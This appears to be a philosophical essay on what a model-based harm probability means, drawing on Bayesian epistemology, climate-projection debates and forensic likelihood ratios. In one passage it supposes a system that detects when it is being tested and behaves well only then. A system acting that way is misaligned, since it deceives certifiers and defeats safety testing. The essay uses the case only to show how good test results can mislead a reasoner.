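The robot has no hopes or hidden motives and never gets bored. It assigns probabilities only to claims that have a clear meaning and are either true or false. It could estimate the probability that Beethoven and Berlioz never met, but not the probability that Beethoven's music is better than Berlioz's. Someone would therefore have to define "serious harm" before the robot could estimate its probability.

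The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a similar figure in 1962, an imaginary person who is completely rational and has a perfect memory. This person's beliefs obey the laws of probability and change only in response to evidence. The person starts by giving every possibility a probability above zero, and treats individual objects alike until evidence distinguishes them.

Carnap cared more about how people form beliefs than about the beliefs they have at a given moment. Suppose two people each watch someone draw balls from an urn, and both then give a probability of 2/3 to the next ball being white. That probability is reasonable for the one who saw mostly white balls and unreasonable for the one who saw mostly black ones. By the same reasoning, nobody can judge whether 3.0 in a million is a rational degree of belief without knowing the prior and the evidence that led to it.

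Timothy Williamson defines evidential probability without appealing to a reasoner with perfect memory and powers of calculation. As Eder explains in *Evidential Probabilities and Credences*, he starts from a distribution that measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". The evidential probability of a claim is its probability under that distribution, given a person's evidence, which Williamson takes to be everything they know. It need not match the degree of belief of any real or imaginary person. The definition assumes that hypotheses have a plausibility before anyone investigates them, and Williamson gives no recipe for calculating that plausibility.

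### Can the evidence permit more than one answer?

If the developers' prior and the certifier's are both rational, one ideal agent would put the probability of harm at 3.0 in a million and another would put it at 12.1 in a million, given the same test results. "What an ideal agent would believe" then doesn't specify a single number, and whether the system passes depends on which agent the rules refer to.

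Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence can ever permit more than one rational degree of belief in a claim. Permissivists think it sometimes can, and defenders of uniqueness think it never can.

Roger White gave an influential argument for uniqueness in 2005. Suppose a juror thinks the evidence permits believing either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. White asks why the juror should weigh the evidence rather than take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, so the juror seems to have no reason to expect careful thought to do better than the pill.

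Miriam Schoenfield replied in 2014 that people have different standards for forming beliefs from evidence, and that each person regards their own as a good guide to the truth. A juror whose standards favour guilt has a reason to refuse the pill, because it might make them believe the defendant is innocent.

This reply defends developers who arrived at their prior honestly, but not developers who tried several priors and kept one that put the system under the limit. They would be choosing their standards to get the result they wanted, much as someone might take a pill that always produced the more convenient belief.

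If uniqueness is true, at most one of the two priors is rational. Someone would still have to find the rational prior quite precisely, because a difference of a few percentage points in the prior probability of the high theory can change the verdict. The existing rules for constructing an impersonal prior give different results.

Carnap's own work shows how hard it is to exclude every prior but one. In 1950 he defined a single measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim, though he didn't insist that it was the only adequate one. Two years later he published an infinite family of measures. For a test with two possible results, safe and unsafe, they give

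P(next run is safe) = (s + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where n is the number of runs so far and s is the number of safe ones. The number λ determines how quickly predictions approach the observed frequency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. After three safe runs out of three, a λ of 2 gives 80 percent and a λ of 20 gives about 57 percent. Both reasoners obey the laws of probability, learn from experience and treat the runs alike. In an unpublished manuscript of 1957, Carnap wrote that subjective factors, such as how cautious a person is, would have to influence the choice. He later left open whether further requirements might reduce the options to one.

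Even if permissivism is true, ideal agents who start from different priors can sometimes agree that the risk is under the limit without agreeing on its exact probability. After a second round of good tests, an ideal agent would reach that conclusion from either prior, so nobody has to choose between the two. But someone still has to decide whether a more pessimistic prior would also have been rational.

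### Knowing everything that follows

An ideal agent is usually assumed to be logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For Jaynes, two logically equivalent claims must be equally plausible, even if proving them equivalent takes an immense amount of mathematical work. No actual computation can meet this standard for every claim.

Suppose a system's safety depends on a shutdown program, and the code determines whether any permitted input will make the program freeze. Engineers who have tried a million inputs without a freeze might reasonably assign a small probability to such an input existing. An ideal agent that knew the code would assign a probability of 0 or 1. The engineers' number falls in between because nobody has finished working out what the code implies, so it can't be the ideal agent's degree of belief.

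The three-theory example avoids this problem because each theory's rate of harm is given and the arithmetic is easy. With a realistic world model, the machine has to estimate the posterior instead of computing it exactly, so the problem arises.

One reply is that an ideal can be a standard even if nobody can meet it. Eder quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who points out that we call people with paranoid delusions irrational without implying that they could do better. Likewise, the exact posterior can be the right standard for a machine that will never reach it. But the machine's number is then only an estimate of what the ideal agent believes, and a small error in the high theory's probability can reverse the verdict.

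Timothy Williamson also used a puzzle about omniscience to argue that evidential probabilities can't be an ideal agent's degrees of belief. Suppose "a program with this code never freezes" is a logical truth, but so hard to prove that our evidence makes it very probable that no one is confident of it. Now take the claim "a program with this code never freezes, and no one is confident that it never freezes". Since the first half is a logical truth, the whole claim is as probable on our evidence as the second half, and so very probable. Yet a perfect reasoner can't sensibly be confident of the whole claim, because its own confidence in the first half would make the second half false. It would also know that it was confident, whereas we know of nobody who is, so Williamson concluded that no perfectly rational being could have exactly our evidence.

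Eder offers several solutions to the puzzle. "No one" might mean "no human", in which case a non-human reasoner can believe both halves. We could also imagine an agent that is perfect at logic and mathematics but lacks perfect knowledge of its own mind. Eder thinks this is legitimate because we construct ideal agents and can adjust them to our needs. She prefers to drop the agent and speak of the degree of belief that a person would have if things were as they ought to be. The puzzle then shows only that having our evidence is in some way less than ideal, though this leaves it unclear what people with that evidence should believe.

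The puzzle matters little for most harm probabilities, because whether a plant catches fire doesn't depend on what a perfect reasoner thinks about it. The unfinished computation is a more serious problem, since it affects any number a large world model produces.

### Evidence the machine doesn't have

Carnap held that a person's degree of belief should rest on all the relevant evidence available to them, but a machine can use only the data it has. Suppose an engineer remembers a near miss in the laboratory that nobody entered into the test records, and that it was five times as probable under the high theory as under either of the others. The machine's figure is still 3.0 in a million. The near miss exactly cancels the effect of the good test results, so anyone who holds the developers' prior and takes the near miss into account should put the probability of harm at 11.0 in a million, which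 is high enough to fail the system.

One reply is that the proposal concerns a reasoner who has only the machine's evidence. Jaynes's robot also works only with the evidence people give it, and it breaks no rule by ignoring a near miss that is missing from that evidence. This reply makes the proposal consistent but less useful, because the people deciding know about the near miss. Williamson objected on similar grounds to limiting evidential probability to evidence that a perfectly rational being could have. He thought people care about what is probable on their own evidence.

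The machine may also have evidence that the people lack. A machine trained on a vast library could take into account thousands of accident reports that no certifier has read. To combine the two bodies of evidence, a certifier would have to know where they overlap. If the machine's data included an email in which the engineer described the near miss, the machine's figure would already be 11.0 in a million. Counting the near miss again would raise it to 49 in a million.

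### Theories outside the set

An ideal agent wouldn't be certain that one of the developers' three theories is true, since neither logic nor the test results rule out a fourth. Such certainty would violate Carnap's requirement that no possibility start with a probability of zero.

Suppose that after the tests an agent assigns a probability of 1 percent to theories nobody has listed and divides the other 99 percent among the listed theories in the developers' proportions. Its probability of harm exceeds the limit of 10 in a million if the average chance of harm under the unlisted theories is more than about 700 in a million. The agent needs a figure for that average, but nobody can calculate one from theories that nobody has written down.

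The unlisted theories also affect what the tests show. Imagine a fourth theory, on which the system can tell when it is being tested and always does well then, but has a 1,000 in a million chance of causing serious harm in use. Give it a prior of 1 percent and shrink the developers' other priors in proportion. Good results have a probability of 1 under this theory, so each good round makes it more probable:

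| | Harm probability with three theories, per million | With the fourth theory added, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| After one good round | 3.0 | 22.9 |
| After two good rounds | 1.4 | 40.5 |

The good results that reassure the developers should worry a reasoner who takes the fourth theory seriously, even if that reasoner thinks the theory is unlikely.

Even if designers make the set of theories much larger, no computer can cover everything. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that for any method like Carnap's that a computer can carry out, there is some computable pattern that the method never accepts with near certainty, even if every observation fits the pattern. Carnap took up Putnam's suggestion that a method might depend on which hypotheses scientists have proposed. On that approach, the ideal agent's belief can change when somebody thinks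 of a new theory, even without new data.

An ideal agent could also accept 3.0 in a million as a model-relative probability, supposing the set contains the truth, and still have a different degree of belief in harm.

### Is there anyone there to hold the belief?

Jaynes called his robot imaginary but also "quite literally real", because computers now carry out nearly every difficult probability calculation. He added that very few of their programs satisfy all of his requirements. An actual computer may have degrees of belief, but they needn't match the perfect robot's.

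The perfect robot holds only the opinions that its rules, prior and evidence determine. If someone asked why it gives the high theory a probability of 1 percent, any answer would come from its designers. The informed technical community in earthquake studies posed much the same problem, because reviewers couldn't consult it.

Whether the ideal agent adds anything depends partly on whether the evidence permits only one degree of belief, which is the dispute about uniqueness. If it does, then "an ideal agent would believe 3.0 in a million" and "the evidence supports 3.0 in a million" are equivalent, and the agent is a vivid way of talking about support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logical reading of probability that leaves out the agent. On this reading, the laws of probability constrain degrees of belief as logic constrains true and false statements, without describing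 anybody's mind.

If the evidence permits several degrees of belief, the ideal agent needs a prior from somewhere. Eder mentions the option of giving each person an ideal counterpart, who is perfectly rational but otherwise just like them. The developers' counterpart could then have a degree of belief of 3.0 in a million and the certifier's 12.1 in a million, provided that each also shared the assumption that one of the three theories is true. These are claims about what their own assumptions commit the developers and the certifier to, which they may not have worked out or may not like. Neither claim makes the ideal agent a further party with a view of its own.

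The number can describe the evidence correctly even if nobody adopts it as their degree of belief. Eder considers a principle under which people ought not to have a degree of belief that differs from the evidential probability, but may have none. Developers who never formed an opinion about the risk would satisfy this principle.

Jaynes warned against mistaking one's own state of information for a fact about the world, and thought ordinary grammar encourages the mistake. "The room is noisy" describes how the room seems to the speaker, while "there is noise in the room" asserts that something exists there. On the ideal-agent reading, "the system has a 3 in a million chance of causing serious harm" describes what follows from a body of evidence and a prior, though it sounds like a description of the system. Someone who says it should be ready to defend that prior or say whose it is.

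## Could it be nobody's belief?

Scientists often give positive probabilities to theories that they know are false. For example, meteorologists relate the highest wind speed in a tropical storm to its lowest air pressure with the formula

wind speed = a × (1010 − pressure)ⁿ + error,

and a Bayesian analysis can spread probability over the possible values of a and n. The formula rests on assumptions that no real storm satisfies, so no pair of values gives the true relationship. Linguists do something similar when they draw family trees of languages, as if each language split in an instant and its descendants then stayed apart forever.

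Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, uses both examples to show that this practice conflicts with reading probability as degree of belief. Anyone who knows a theory is false must give it a probability of 0 or break the laws of probability. No data can raise a prior of 0, so an analyst who obeyed those laws would have to discard every theory before looking at the data.

The three-theory example has the same problem, so Williamson and Goldstein's objection to averaging over models applies to it. Before running any tests, the developers can be fairly sure that their world model is misspecified and leaves out the system's true rate of harm.

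### How a misspecified model handles data

More data don't correct misspecification. Suppose the developers run many rounds of tests and get good results in 30 percent of them. The chance of good results is 50 percent under the low and middle theories and 10 percent under the high theory, so all three are wrong.

Each good round divides the odds of the high theory against the low one by 5, and each bad round multiplies them by 1.8. Ten rounds with three good results cut those odds roughly in half, because 0.2³ × 1.8⁷ is about 0.49. After a hundred such rounds, the machine gives the high theory almost no probability, and its harm probability has settled at 1.0 in a million. This would happen even if the real chance of harm were 200 in a million.

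Anyone who looked at the test record could see that something was wrong, since none of the three theories predicts 30 percent. The posterior can't reflect this because its probabilities have to add up to 1 over those theories. It would be absurd as a degree of belief, since anyone who held it would be nearly certain that either the low or the middle theory is true, when the results contradict both.

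### Three claims that can't all be true

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, states the conflict as three claims that are jointly inconsistent:

- a positive probability for a theory is someone's degree of belief that the theory is true;
- the theory belongs to a statistical model, along with its rivals;
- the model is a strong idealisation that is probably or certainly false.

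Sprenger keeps the claims about models, because they describe how scientists work, and gives up the claim about belief.

If the set of theories included a catch-all, "none of the above", an analyst who knows that the model is false would have to give the catch-all nearly all the probability. The other theories would be left with 0 or close to it, and the analysis could no longer distinguish between them.

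Vassend considers another repair, giving probabilities to claims such as "the high theory is the best of the three", which can be true even if the high theory is false. The high theory gives good test results a probability of 0.1, but that claim gives them no particular probability, so there is no likelihood to use in Bayes' theorem. Some statisticians have suggested stating only the odds between two models, without saying whether either is true. As Vassend objects, it is just as unclear what odds of 5 to 1 mean when neither model is true.

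### Belief on a supposition

Sprenger's solution is to treat every probability in a Bayesian analysis as hypothetical. If M is the model and H is one of its theories, p_M(H) is the degree of belief someone would have in H, supposing that one of the theories in M correctly describes the system. Nobody has to hold this model-relative probability as an actual degree of belief.

The idea is most familiar in the case of likelihoods. Ramsey wrote that when two people argue about whether E will happen if H is true, they add H hypothetically to what they know and argue about E on that basis. People can agree that two rolls of a fair die have a 1 in 36 chance of giving two sixes, even if no perfectly fair die exists. Unlike Ramsey, Sprenger lets the supposition override what people know as well as add to it, so someone who knows that a die is biased can still suppose that it is fair. Ronald Fisher,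 a statistician who opposed Bayesian methods, similarly thought of the probabilities in his significance tests as hypothetical and not as statements about the real world.

Sprenger extends this treatment from likelihoods to priors and posteriors. Let M be the set of three theories and E the good test results. The developers' result is then

p_M(harm | E) = p_M(low | E) × p_M(harm | low) + p_M(middle | E) × p_M(harm | middle) + p_M(high | E) × p_M(harm | high),

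which is again about 3.0 in a million.

Only the subscript M is new, and it changes what the result means. The supposition removes

- every theory outside the set, such as one on which the system behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it;
- every rate of harm between and beyond the three listed ones;
- any doubt about assumptions that the theories share, for example that the rate of harm stays the same all year.

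Sprenger's reading also removes the commitment to bet. A developer who reports 3.0 in a million in this sense doesn't have to buy or sell the harm ticket at £3. At most, they should regard £3 as a fair price in an imaginary world where one of the three theories is right.

The supposition doesn't settle what the prior should be. Anyone who supposes that the high theory is true has to accept its likelihood of 0.1 for the good results, but supposing only that one of the three theories is true gives no information about which one. The developers and the certifier can therefore make the same supposition and still arrive at 3.0 and 12.1 in a million.

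Sprenger welcomes this freedom, because a general account of Bayesian probabilities shouldn't force everyone to use the same prior. An analyst might favour theories that seem to resemble the actual world, or use a formula that spreads the probability as evenly as possible. Social convention could also require an "impartial" prior, because no other would convince the people with a stake in the result. The developers might accept such a prior for the sake of agreement, but not hold the degrees of belief it gives even if they somehow learned that one of the three theories was true. The 3.0 would then not be anyone's belief, actual or hypothetical.

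### Closest to the truth

Vassend thinks hypothetical probabilities need a further rule for evaluating them, and offers two. On the counterfactual reading, people should consider the possible world most like ours in which one of the theories in the set is true, and ask how probable it is that H is that theory. On the closeness reading, the probability of H is the probability that H is closer to the truth than its rivals. Vassend shows that each reading translates into the other. Ranking possible worlds by their similarity to ours also ranks the theories that are true in them, and a ranking of theories can be turned into a ranking of worlds.

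Either reading lets a false theory have a positive probability, but someone has to say what counts as close. Vassend's example is fitting a straight line to the curved relationship between air pressure and wind speed. Someone designing a building to withstand storms wants the largest error to be small. If they know that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure, they can rule out certain steep lines. The same knowledge counts in favour of steep lines for someone who measures closeness by the smallest error, because they want a line that meets the curve somewhere and a steep line is more likely to do so.

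The choice can reverse the verdict in the three-theory example. Suppose the developers have the opinions in the second column about the system's real rate of harm. They can measure closeness by the difference between two rates or by their ratio:

| Real rate, per million | Developers' probability before the tests | Closest theory by difference | Closest theory by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 90% | Low | Low |
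| 10 to 100 | 5% | Middle | Middle |
| 100 to 505 | 4% | Middle | High |
| Above 505 | 1% | High | High |

A real rate of 200 in a million is closer to the middle theory's rate by difference (190 away, against 800 for the high theory) but closer to the high theory's rate by ratio (a factor of 5, against 20 for the middle theory). The priors for the low, middle and high theories are therefore 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 if the developers measure closeness by difference, and 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 if they measure it by ratio. After one round of good tests, the harm probability is 3.0 in a million in the first case and 11.0 in the second. With a limit of 10 in a million, the system passes in the first case and fails in the second, although the developers' opinions about the real rate are the same in both.

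Vassend concludes that practical aims partly determine which probabilities are rational. Most Bayesians hold instead that a person's probabilities should reflect only their information, and that their aims belong in the values they place on outcomes. Vassend notes that Lindley and Jaynes agreed on this, although they came from rival schools of Bayesian statistics. Aims affect the probabilities when the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its theories is true. If one of the theories is true and the measure of closeness ranks it above all the others, the usual view holds, because "closest to the truth" then just means "true".

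The argument depends on no single measure of closeness being correct. That seems plausible in the wind example. Even if everybody shares the aim of avoiding harm, that aim doesn't determine whether to count errors in a harm probability by difference or by ratio, and developers who wanted to pass could choose the measure that suited them.

The closeness reading also has a problem when the goal is a probability of harm. If the real rate is 400 in a million, the middle theory is the closest by difference, and the calculation then treats the rate as 10 in a million. The weights can be reasonable as probabilities of being closest and still give a poor average. To choose those weights, the developers also needed opinions about the real rate, which they wanted the model to help them estimate.

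### From the model to the world

Sprenger's account explains what 3.0 in a million means inside the model. People who live near the system want to know the probability of harm in the actual world. The law of total probability connects the two:

P(harm) = P(M) × P(harm | M) + P(not M) × P(harm | not M).

P(M) is someone's degree of belief that one of the theories in the model is true. If they are certain that the model is false, P(M) is 0, and the model's answer drops out of the equation. Their belief then comes entirely from the second term, about which the model provides no information.

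Yet people often use false models successfully. Sprenger's example is an engineer who calculates the path of a cannonball from the law of gravitation, ignoring air resistance, and then uses experience and judgement to correct the answer. Sprenger wants people to treat a Bayesian model in the same way, as a device that shows them their hypothetical degrees of belief under reasonable simplifying assumptions. How far to trust its predictions depends on whether it captures the important causes. Sprenger leaves open how, in general, to get from knowledge about a model to knowledge about the system it represents, and adds that non-Bayesian modellers have the same problem.

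The step is harder for a harm probability than for the cannonball, because the developers have no theory of what their model leaves out that is comparable to the engineer's theory of air resistance. The engineer can also fire more cannonballs, whereas the developers can't observe serious harm often enough to measure a rate of a few in a million.

### The dispute over climate projections

Climate scientists have argued about this step for many years. They often project the climate of future decades with an ensemble, a collection of different models or variants of one model. Nobody can check these projections against a long series of similar cases.

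In *Whose Probabilities?*, Parker argued that scientists use ensembles to take account of uncertainty but are still far from investigating it comprehensively. Parker defended a middle position in the debate over turning ensemble results into probabilities. It sets three requirements. Roughly, somebody must be willing to hold the probabilities as their own (ownership), there must be good reasons for them (justification), and they must not depend too much on debatable choices of method (robustness).

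In *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, Katzav, Thompson and colleagues draw on Parker to test whether a distribution expresses people's uncertainty by asking whether those people really believe it. If they add caveats so serious that they don't, the distribution doesn't fully represent their uncertainty. The developers' figure of 3.0 in a million would fail this test if they suspected that they had left out an important theory. The figure is also not very robust, because another reasonable prior raises it to 12.1.

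Parker and Sprenger could both be right. Sprenger can accept a probability that is nobody's degree of belief because it only describes what follows inside a model. Parker's requirements apply when scientists offer the probability as a prediction about the actual climate.

### What the official projections mean by probability

British government projections first attached probabilities to different amounts of climate change in 2009. Murphy, Sexton and colleagues (2009), in *UK Climate Projections science report*, combined many variants of the Met Office's climate model with twelve models from other centres. A probability in the projections was the relative degree to which the available evidence supported an outcome, "as generated by the UKCP09 methodology", and it would change if the evidence changed. They warned readers that these probabilities weren't like those in a game of dice.

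The Met Office's *UKCP18 Guidance* (2018), which accompanies the next set of projections, rules out the frequency reading because there will be only one future climate. It defines a probability as the degree to which an outcome is consistent with the information used in the analysis. But it explains a 10 percent probability in plain language as "we are 10% certain", and adds that this depends on the data, current understanding and chosen methodology. That wording sounds like somebody's belief, even though the definition is about evidence.

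The projections are also openly conditional on future greenhouse gas emissions. The Met Office gives separate results for different emissions scenarios because scientists can't reliably say how probable each one is, so a reader who sees a probability for one scenario knows that it assumes those emissions. The probabilities also depend on the choice of models and statistical methods, which is much harder for most readers to see. Baldissera Pacchetti (2021) rated the probabilistic projections below the global ones in the same set because they lacked transparency and had no theory to support their method of estimating uncertainty.

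The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research, has a different difficulty. It uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, traced some statements that use these terms to the studies behind them and found that the studies used two kinds of statistics.

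Some methods are frequentist. They measure how often a procedure would lead people to a wrong conclusion in the long run, and they don't give a theory a probability. Suppose that 300,000 copies of a system each ran for a year without causing serious harm. If the yearly chance of harm were 10 in a million or more, a record this clean would occur at most 5 percent of the time. A frequentist can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 10 in a million. Giving that claim a 95 percent probability is different, because it would require a prior.

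The IPCC's estimate of how much greenhouse gases had warmed the planet between 1951 and 2010 came from frequentist confidence intervals. Its estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled came from Bayesian posteriors, whose priors weren't necessarily the IPCC's own. In a later report, it combined results from both methods. One Bayesian study estimated human-caused warming by 2010–2019 at 0.89 to 1.17 °C, a frequentist study at 0.92 to 1.30 °C, and a third study at 0.94 to 1.22 °C. The IPCC took the smallest range covering all three, with endpoints in tenths of a degree, which was 0.8 to 1.3 °C, and called it "likely".

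The three original ranges were 90 percent ranges, which would normally count as "very likely". The IPCC sometimes weakens its wording in this way to allow for uncertainty that the studies don't capture. So the final probability is neither a frequentist confidence level nor a posterior, and no person or group calculated it from their own prior. Dethier quotes Jonathan Rougier and Michel Crucifix as saying that "no one owns the judgements" in IPCC reports.

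Dethier concludes that an IPCC probability is a "thin" score. It measures, from 0 to 1, how compatible a claim is with the evidence, according to whichever method the IPCC considers the best available. This lets the IPCC compare studies without settling which statistical school is right. But nobody can put the score directly into a calculation of expected costs, the way they could with a degree of belief.

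A harm probability from a purely Bayesian machine has a more definite meaning than that, because it is a posterior relative to a stated model. But it could easily lose this meaning. If a certifier compared the 3.0 in a million with a frequentist limit from operating records and then raised the figure a little to be safe, the new figure would be a thin score too.

### Do models show only what is possible?

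Katzav and colleagues would prefer climate scientists not to offer probability distributions at all. They describe two good ways to support such a distribution. Forecasters can compare many past forecasts with what happened, as they do for the weather. Or they can rely on a theory so well confirmed that it shows how much a model's simplifications matter, as theories of gravitation may do for the solar system.

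Long-range climate projections have neither kind of support. Experts therefore don't know which possible futures their models leave out, and any single probability distribution involves arbitrary choices about its limits and its shape within them. An ensemble also often consists of whichever models are available, and these share biases. Katzav and colleagues imagine a forecaster who runs a weather model five times, sees no rain at a certain place ten days ahead and announces a 0 percent chance of rain. An event organiser who believed this wouldn't plan for rain. Katzav and colleagues favour methods that describe which outcomes are possible, an approach philosophers call possibilism.

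In *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, Dethier (2023) replies that this would throw away real knowledge. All models simplify, but some provide information about the actual world. Climate models from the 1970s, for example, have predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well. Listing only possibilities leaves out some of what scientists know, though a probability distribution may imply more knowledge than they have. Which error is worse depends on how the results are used.

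Dethier also points out that scientists use climate models to work out how much of past warming humans caused. They need the models to estimate the pattern of warming that each cause would produce. If models showed only what was possible, scientists could conclude only that humans had possibly caused a certain amount of warming, which is far weaker than what they believe they have established.

Possibilism does no better with extreme outcomes. If models behaved like random draws from the correct distribution, scientists would need 14 of them to have an even chance of seeing any result from the most extreme 5 percent. Real ensembles have tended to contain too few extremes, so a list of the outcomes they produce is likely to leave out the worst ones. Scientists can at least try to correct a probability distribution for this by widening it. Dethier claims only that a probabilistic reading is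 sometimes justified. In an earlier paper, *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts* (2022), Dethier recommends treating the probabilities from an ensemble as evidence rather than as an expert's verdict.

Dethier's best argument is the track record of climate models, and a model of harm from a new kind of system doesn't have one. By the standards of Katzav and colleagues, the developers shouldn't offer 3.0 in a million as a probability of actual harm. But possibilism would give the certifier very little basis for a decision. Serious harm is possible under both the low theory and the high one, so "serious harm is possible" applies to almost any system.

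### Meaningless, conditional or a measure of evidence

Even if 3.0 in a million is nobody's belief, it still has a meaning. It follows from a set of theories, a prior and some test results, and anyone can check the calculation for mistakes. It would be meaningless only if someone quoted it without the theories and the prior, because readers couldn't tell what it followed from.

The harm probability is a measure of evidence only in a loose sense, because it also depends on a prior. The developers and the certifier have the same evidence but different priors, so they get different numbers. The evidence still shifts their comparison of the theories equally, because the good results are five times as probable under the low theory as under the high one. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, and it doesn't depend on either party's prior. Murphy and colleagues define probability as the support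 that the evidence gives according to their methodology. This definition allows for dependence on a prior, but support according to a particular methodology is very close to a model-relative probability.

"Conditional" is the most accurate of the three descriptions, but the condition is unusual. A conditional belief normally becomes an actual belief when the condition comes true. Someone who thinks a train has a 30 percent chance of being late if it snows will give a delay that probability once they see snow. Here the condition is that one of the three theories is exactly true. Nobody will ever find that out, and the developers have good reason to think that none of them is. They can adopt 3.0 in a million as their actual degree of belief only if they judge that the model resembles the real system closely enough. They have to make that judgement themselves, and the model's posterior would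 be just as concentrated if they were wrong.

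## Can one party's probability be handed to another to use?

The good test results are five times as likely under the low theory as under the high one, whatever prior someone starts from. The developers might therefore do better to give the certifier that ratio instead of a harm probability, and let the certifier combine it with its own prior. Many forensic scientists favour the same division of labour in criminal courts, though others dispute that probability theory supports it.

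Forensic scientists usually call a Bayes factor a likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem uses it to revise the odds of a hypothesis, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a shooting in which any of 100,000 guns could have been the weapon. Suppose the marks on a bullet are 10,000 times more probable if one particular gun fired it than if another did. The prior odds for that gun are about 1 to 100,000, so even with such a high ratio, the posterior odds are only 1 to 10, and that gun probably didn't fire the bullet.

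An examiner can judge the likelihood ratio by studying the marks, but the prior odds depend on the rest of the case. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* therefore places the prior odds outside the expert's field and recommends that the expert give only the ratio. The jurors would supply the prior odds.

### Whose ratio belongs in the formula?

Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayes' theorem describes how one person's beliefs should fit together. For a juror, the full formula is

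juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × juror's likelihood ratio.

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that Bayesian decision theory does not support replacing a juror's likelihood ratio with an expert's, because the theory applies to a person's own decisions and not to passing information from one person to another.

The expert's likelihood ratio and the juror's can differ because the ratio usually depends on prior probabilities. The hypothesis that someone else left the stain covers many possible people, and the suspect's brother is more likely to match it than a stranger is. Anyone who calculates the ratio must decide how probable each of these people was as the source before considering the match.

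The same thing happens in the three-theory example when the low theory is compared with the other two taken together. Assuming the low theory is false, the developers give the middle theory 90 percent and the high theory 10 percent, so the probability of the good results is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The certifier gives them 75 and 25 percent, so the probability is 0.40. Under the low theory, the probability of the results is 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 1.09 for the developers and 1.25 for the certifier, although they agree on how probable the results are under each theory.

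People may also disagree about the likelihoods. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) gives the example of a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Three people apply Bayes' theorem correctly and reach different probabilities of heads on the next toss. One who is convinced that the tosses are fair gets 0.5, one who starts with no idea of the machine's bias gets 0.6, and one who suspects that each toss depends on the one before gets 0.325.

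### What the two sides disagree about

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Response to "Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Evidence"*, reply that nobody advocates the practice Lund and Iyer attack. They agree that a juror shouldn't accept an expert's ratio without further thought, and point out that courts often explore the basis for such numbers. But they consider the likelihood ratio the most informative summary of the evidence, and want experts to present it and explain how they arrived at it.

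Colin Aitken, Anders Nordgaard and two coauthors defended the likelihood ratio in *Frontiers in Genetics* with an argument from the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose the value of a piece of evidence depends only on x, its probability if the hypothesis is true, and y, its probability if the hypothesis is false. Adding the result of an irrelevant fair coin toss to the evidence halves both x and y, but it shouldn't change the value. The value must therefore depend only on x/y, the likelihood ratio.

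Lund and Iyer accept the argument but deny that it answers their objection. It shows that anyone who weighs evidence needs a likelihood ratio, but not that one person should use another's. Good imagined a single judge, and said he did so to avoid the complication of several people with different probabilities.

Aitken and Nordgaard had also argued that a juror can adopt the expert's ratio if the juror's other information is independent of the scientific evidence. Lund and Iyer found a gap in the proof. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, but once you know they came out the same, you can infer either one from the other. Likewise, something a juror has heard elsewhere in the trial may become relevant to the scientific evidence once the juror supposes the defendant is guilty. Even without that gap, to adopt the ratio the juror would have to treat all the expert's modelling choices as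 facts.

Lund and Iyer now agree with Gittelson's group on most of the mathematics. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, which supports likelihood ratios, also calls them personal and concludes that experts "assign" them rather than estimate them. The two groups disagree about what an expert should tell a court. Gittelson and colleagues would put the ratio first and use the rest to explain it. Lund and Iyer would put the method's record on samples of known origin first, and would have experts discuss a range of reasonable ratios.

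They also reject the claim that nobody advocates the hybrid formula, quoting advice from 1992 that an expert in a paternity case should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". In their view, even experts who never say this encourage use of the formula if they present a ratio without explaining that jurors need to form their own. They compare this to telling people that they should have coffee, bringing them a cup and expecting them to make another. Neither side can settle by mathematics whether jurors do misunderstand in this way, because that is a question about how people behave.

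### What a reported ratio is worth to the person who hears it

According to Lund and Iyer, a juror who reasons by Bayes' theorem treats the expert's ratio as a new piece of evidence. The juror asks how likely the expert would be to report this ratio if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false. *Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* explains that the distinction between an event and a report of it comes from the evidence scholar David Schum.

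Suppose a laboratory reports a ratio of 1,000 for the hypothesis that a suspect left a stain. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the suspect's DNA would always produce this report and that a stranger's would match by coincidence once in 1,000 times. But suppose that the laboratory sometimes mixes up samples, and that such an error would produce the same report 1 percent of the time when the stain is a stranger's. The probability of the report is then 1 if the hypothesis is true and

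0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011

if it is false. The report is therefore worth 1/0.011, or about 91. A juror with prior odds of 1 to 100 who used the ratio of 1,000 would reach odds of 10 to 1 that the suspect left the stain. Using 91 instead gives odds slightly worse than even.

The error rate also limits how strongly the report can count as evidence for the juror. Even if the laboratory had reported a ratio of a billion, the juror should still treat it as a ratio of only about 100. Better chemistry or statistics can't raise that limit unless they also make mix-ups rarer.

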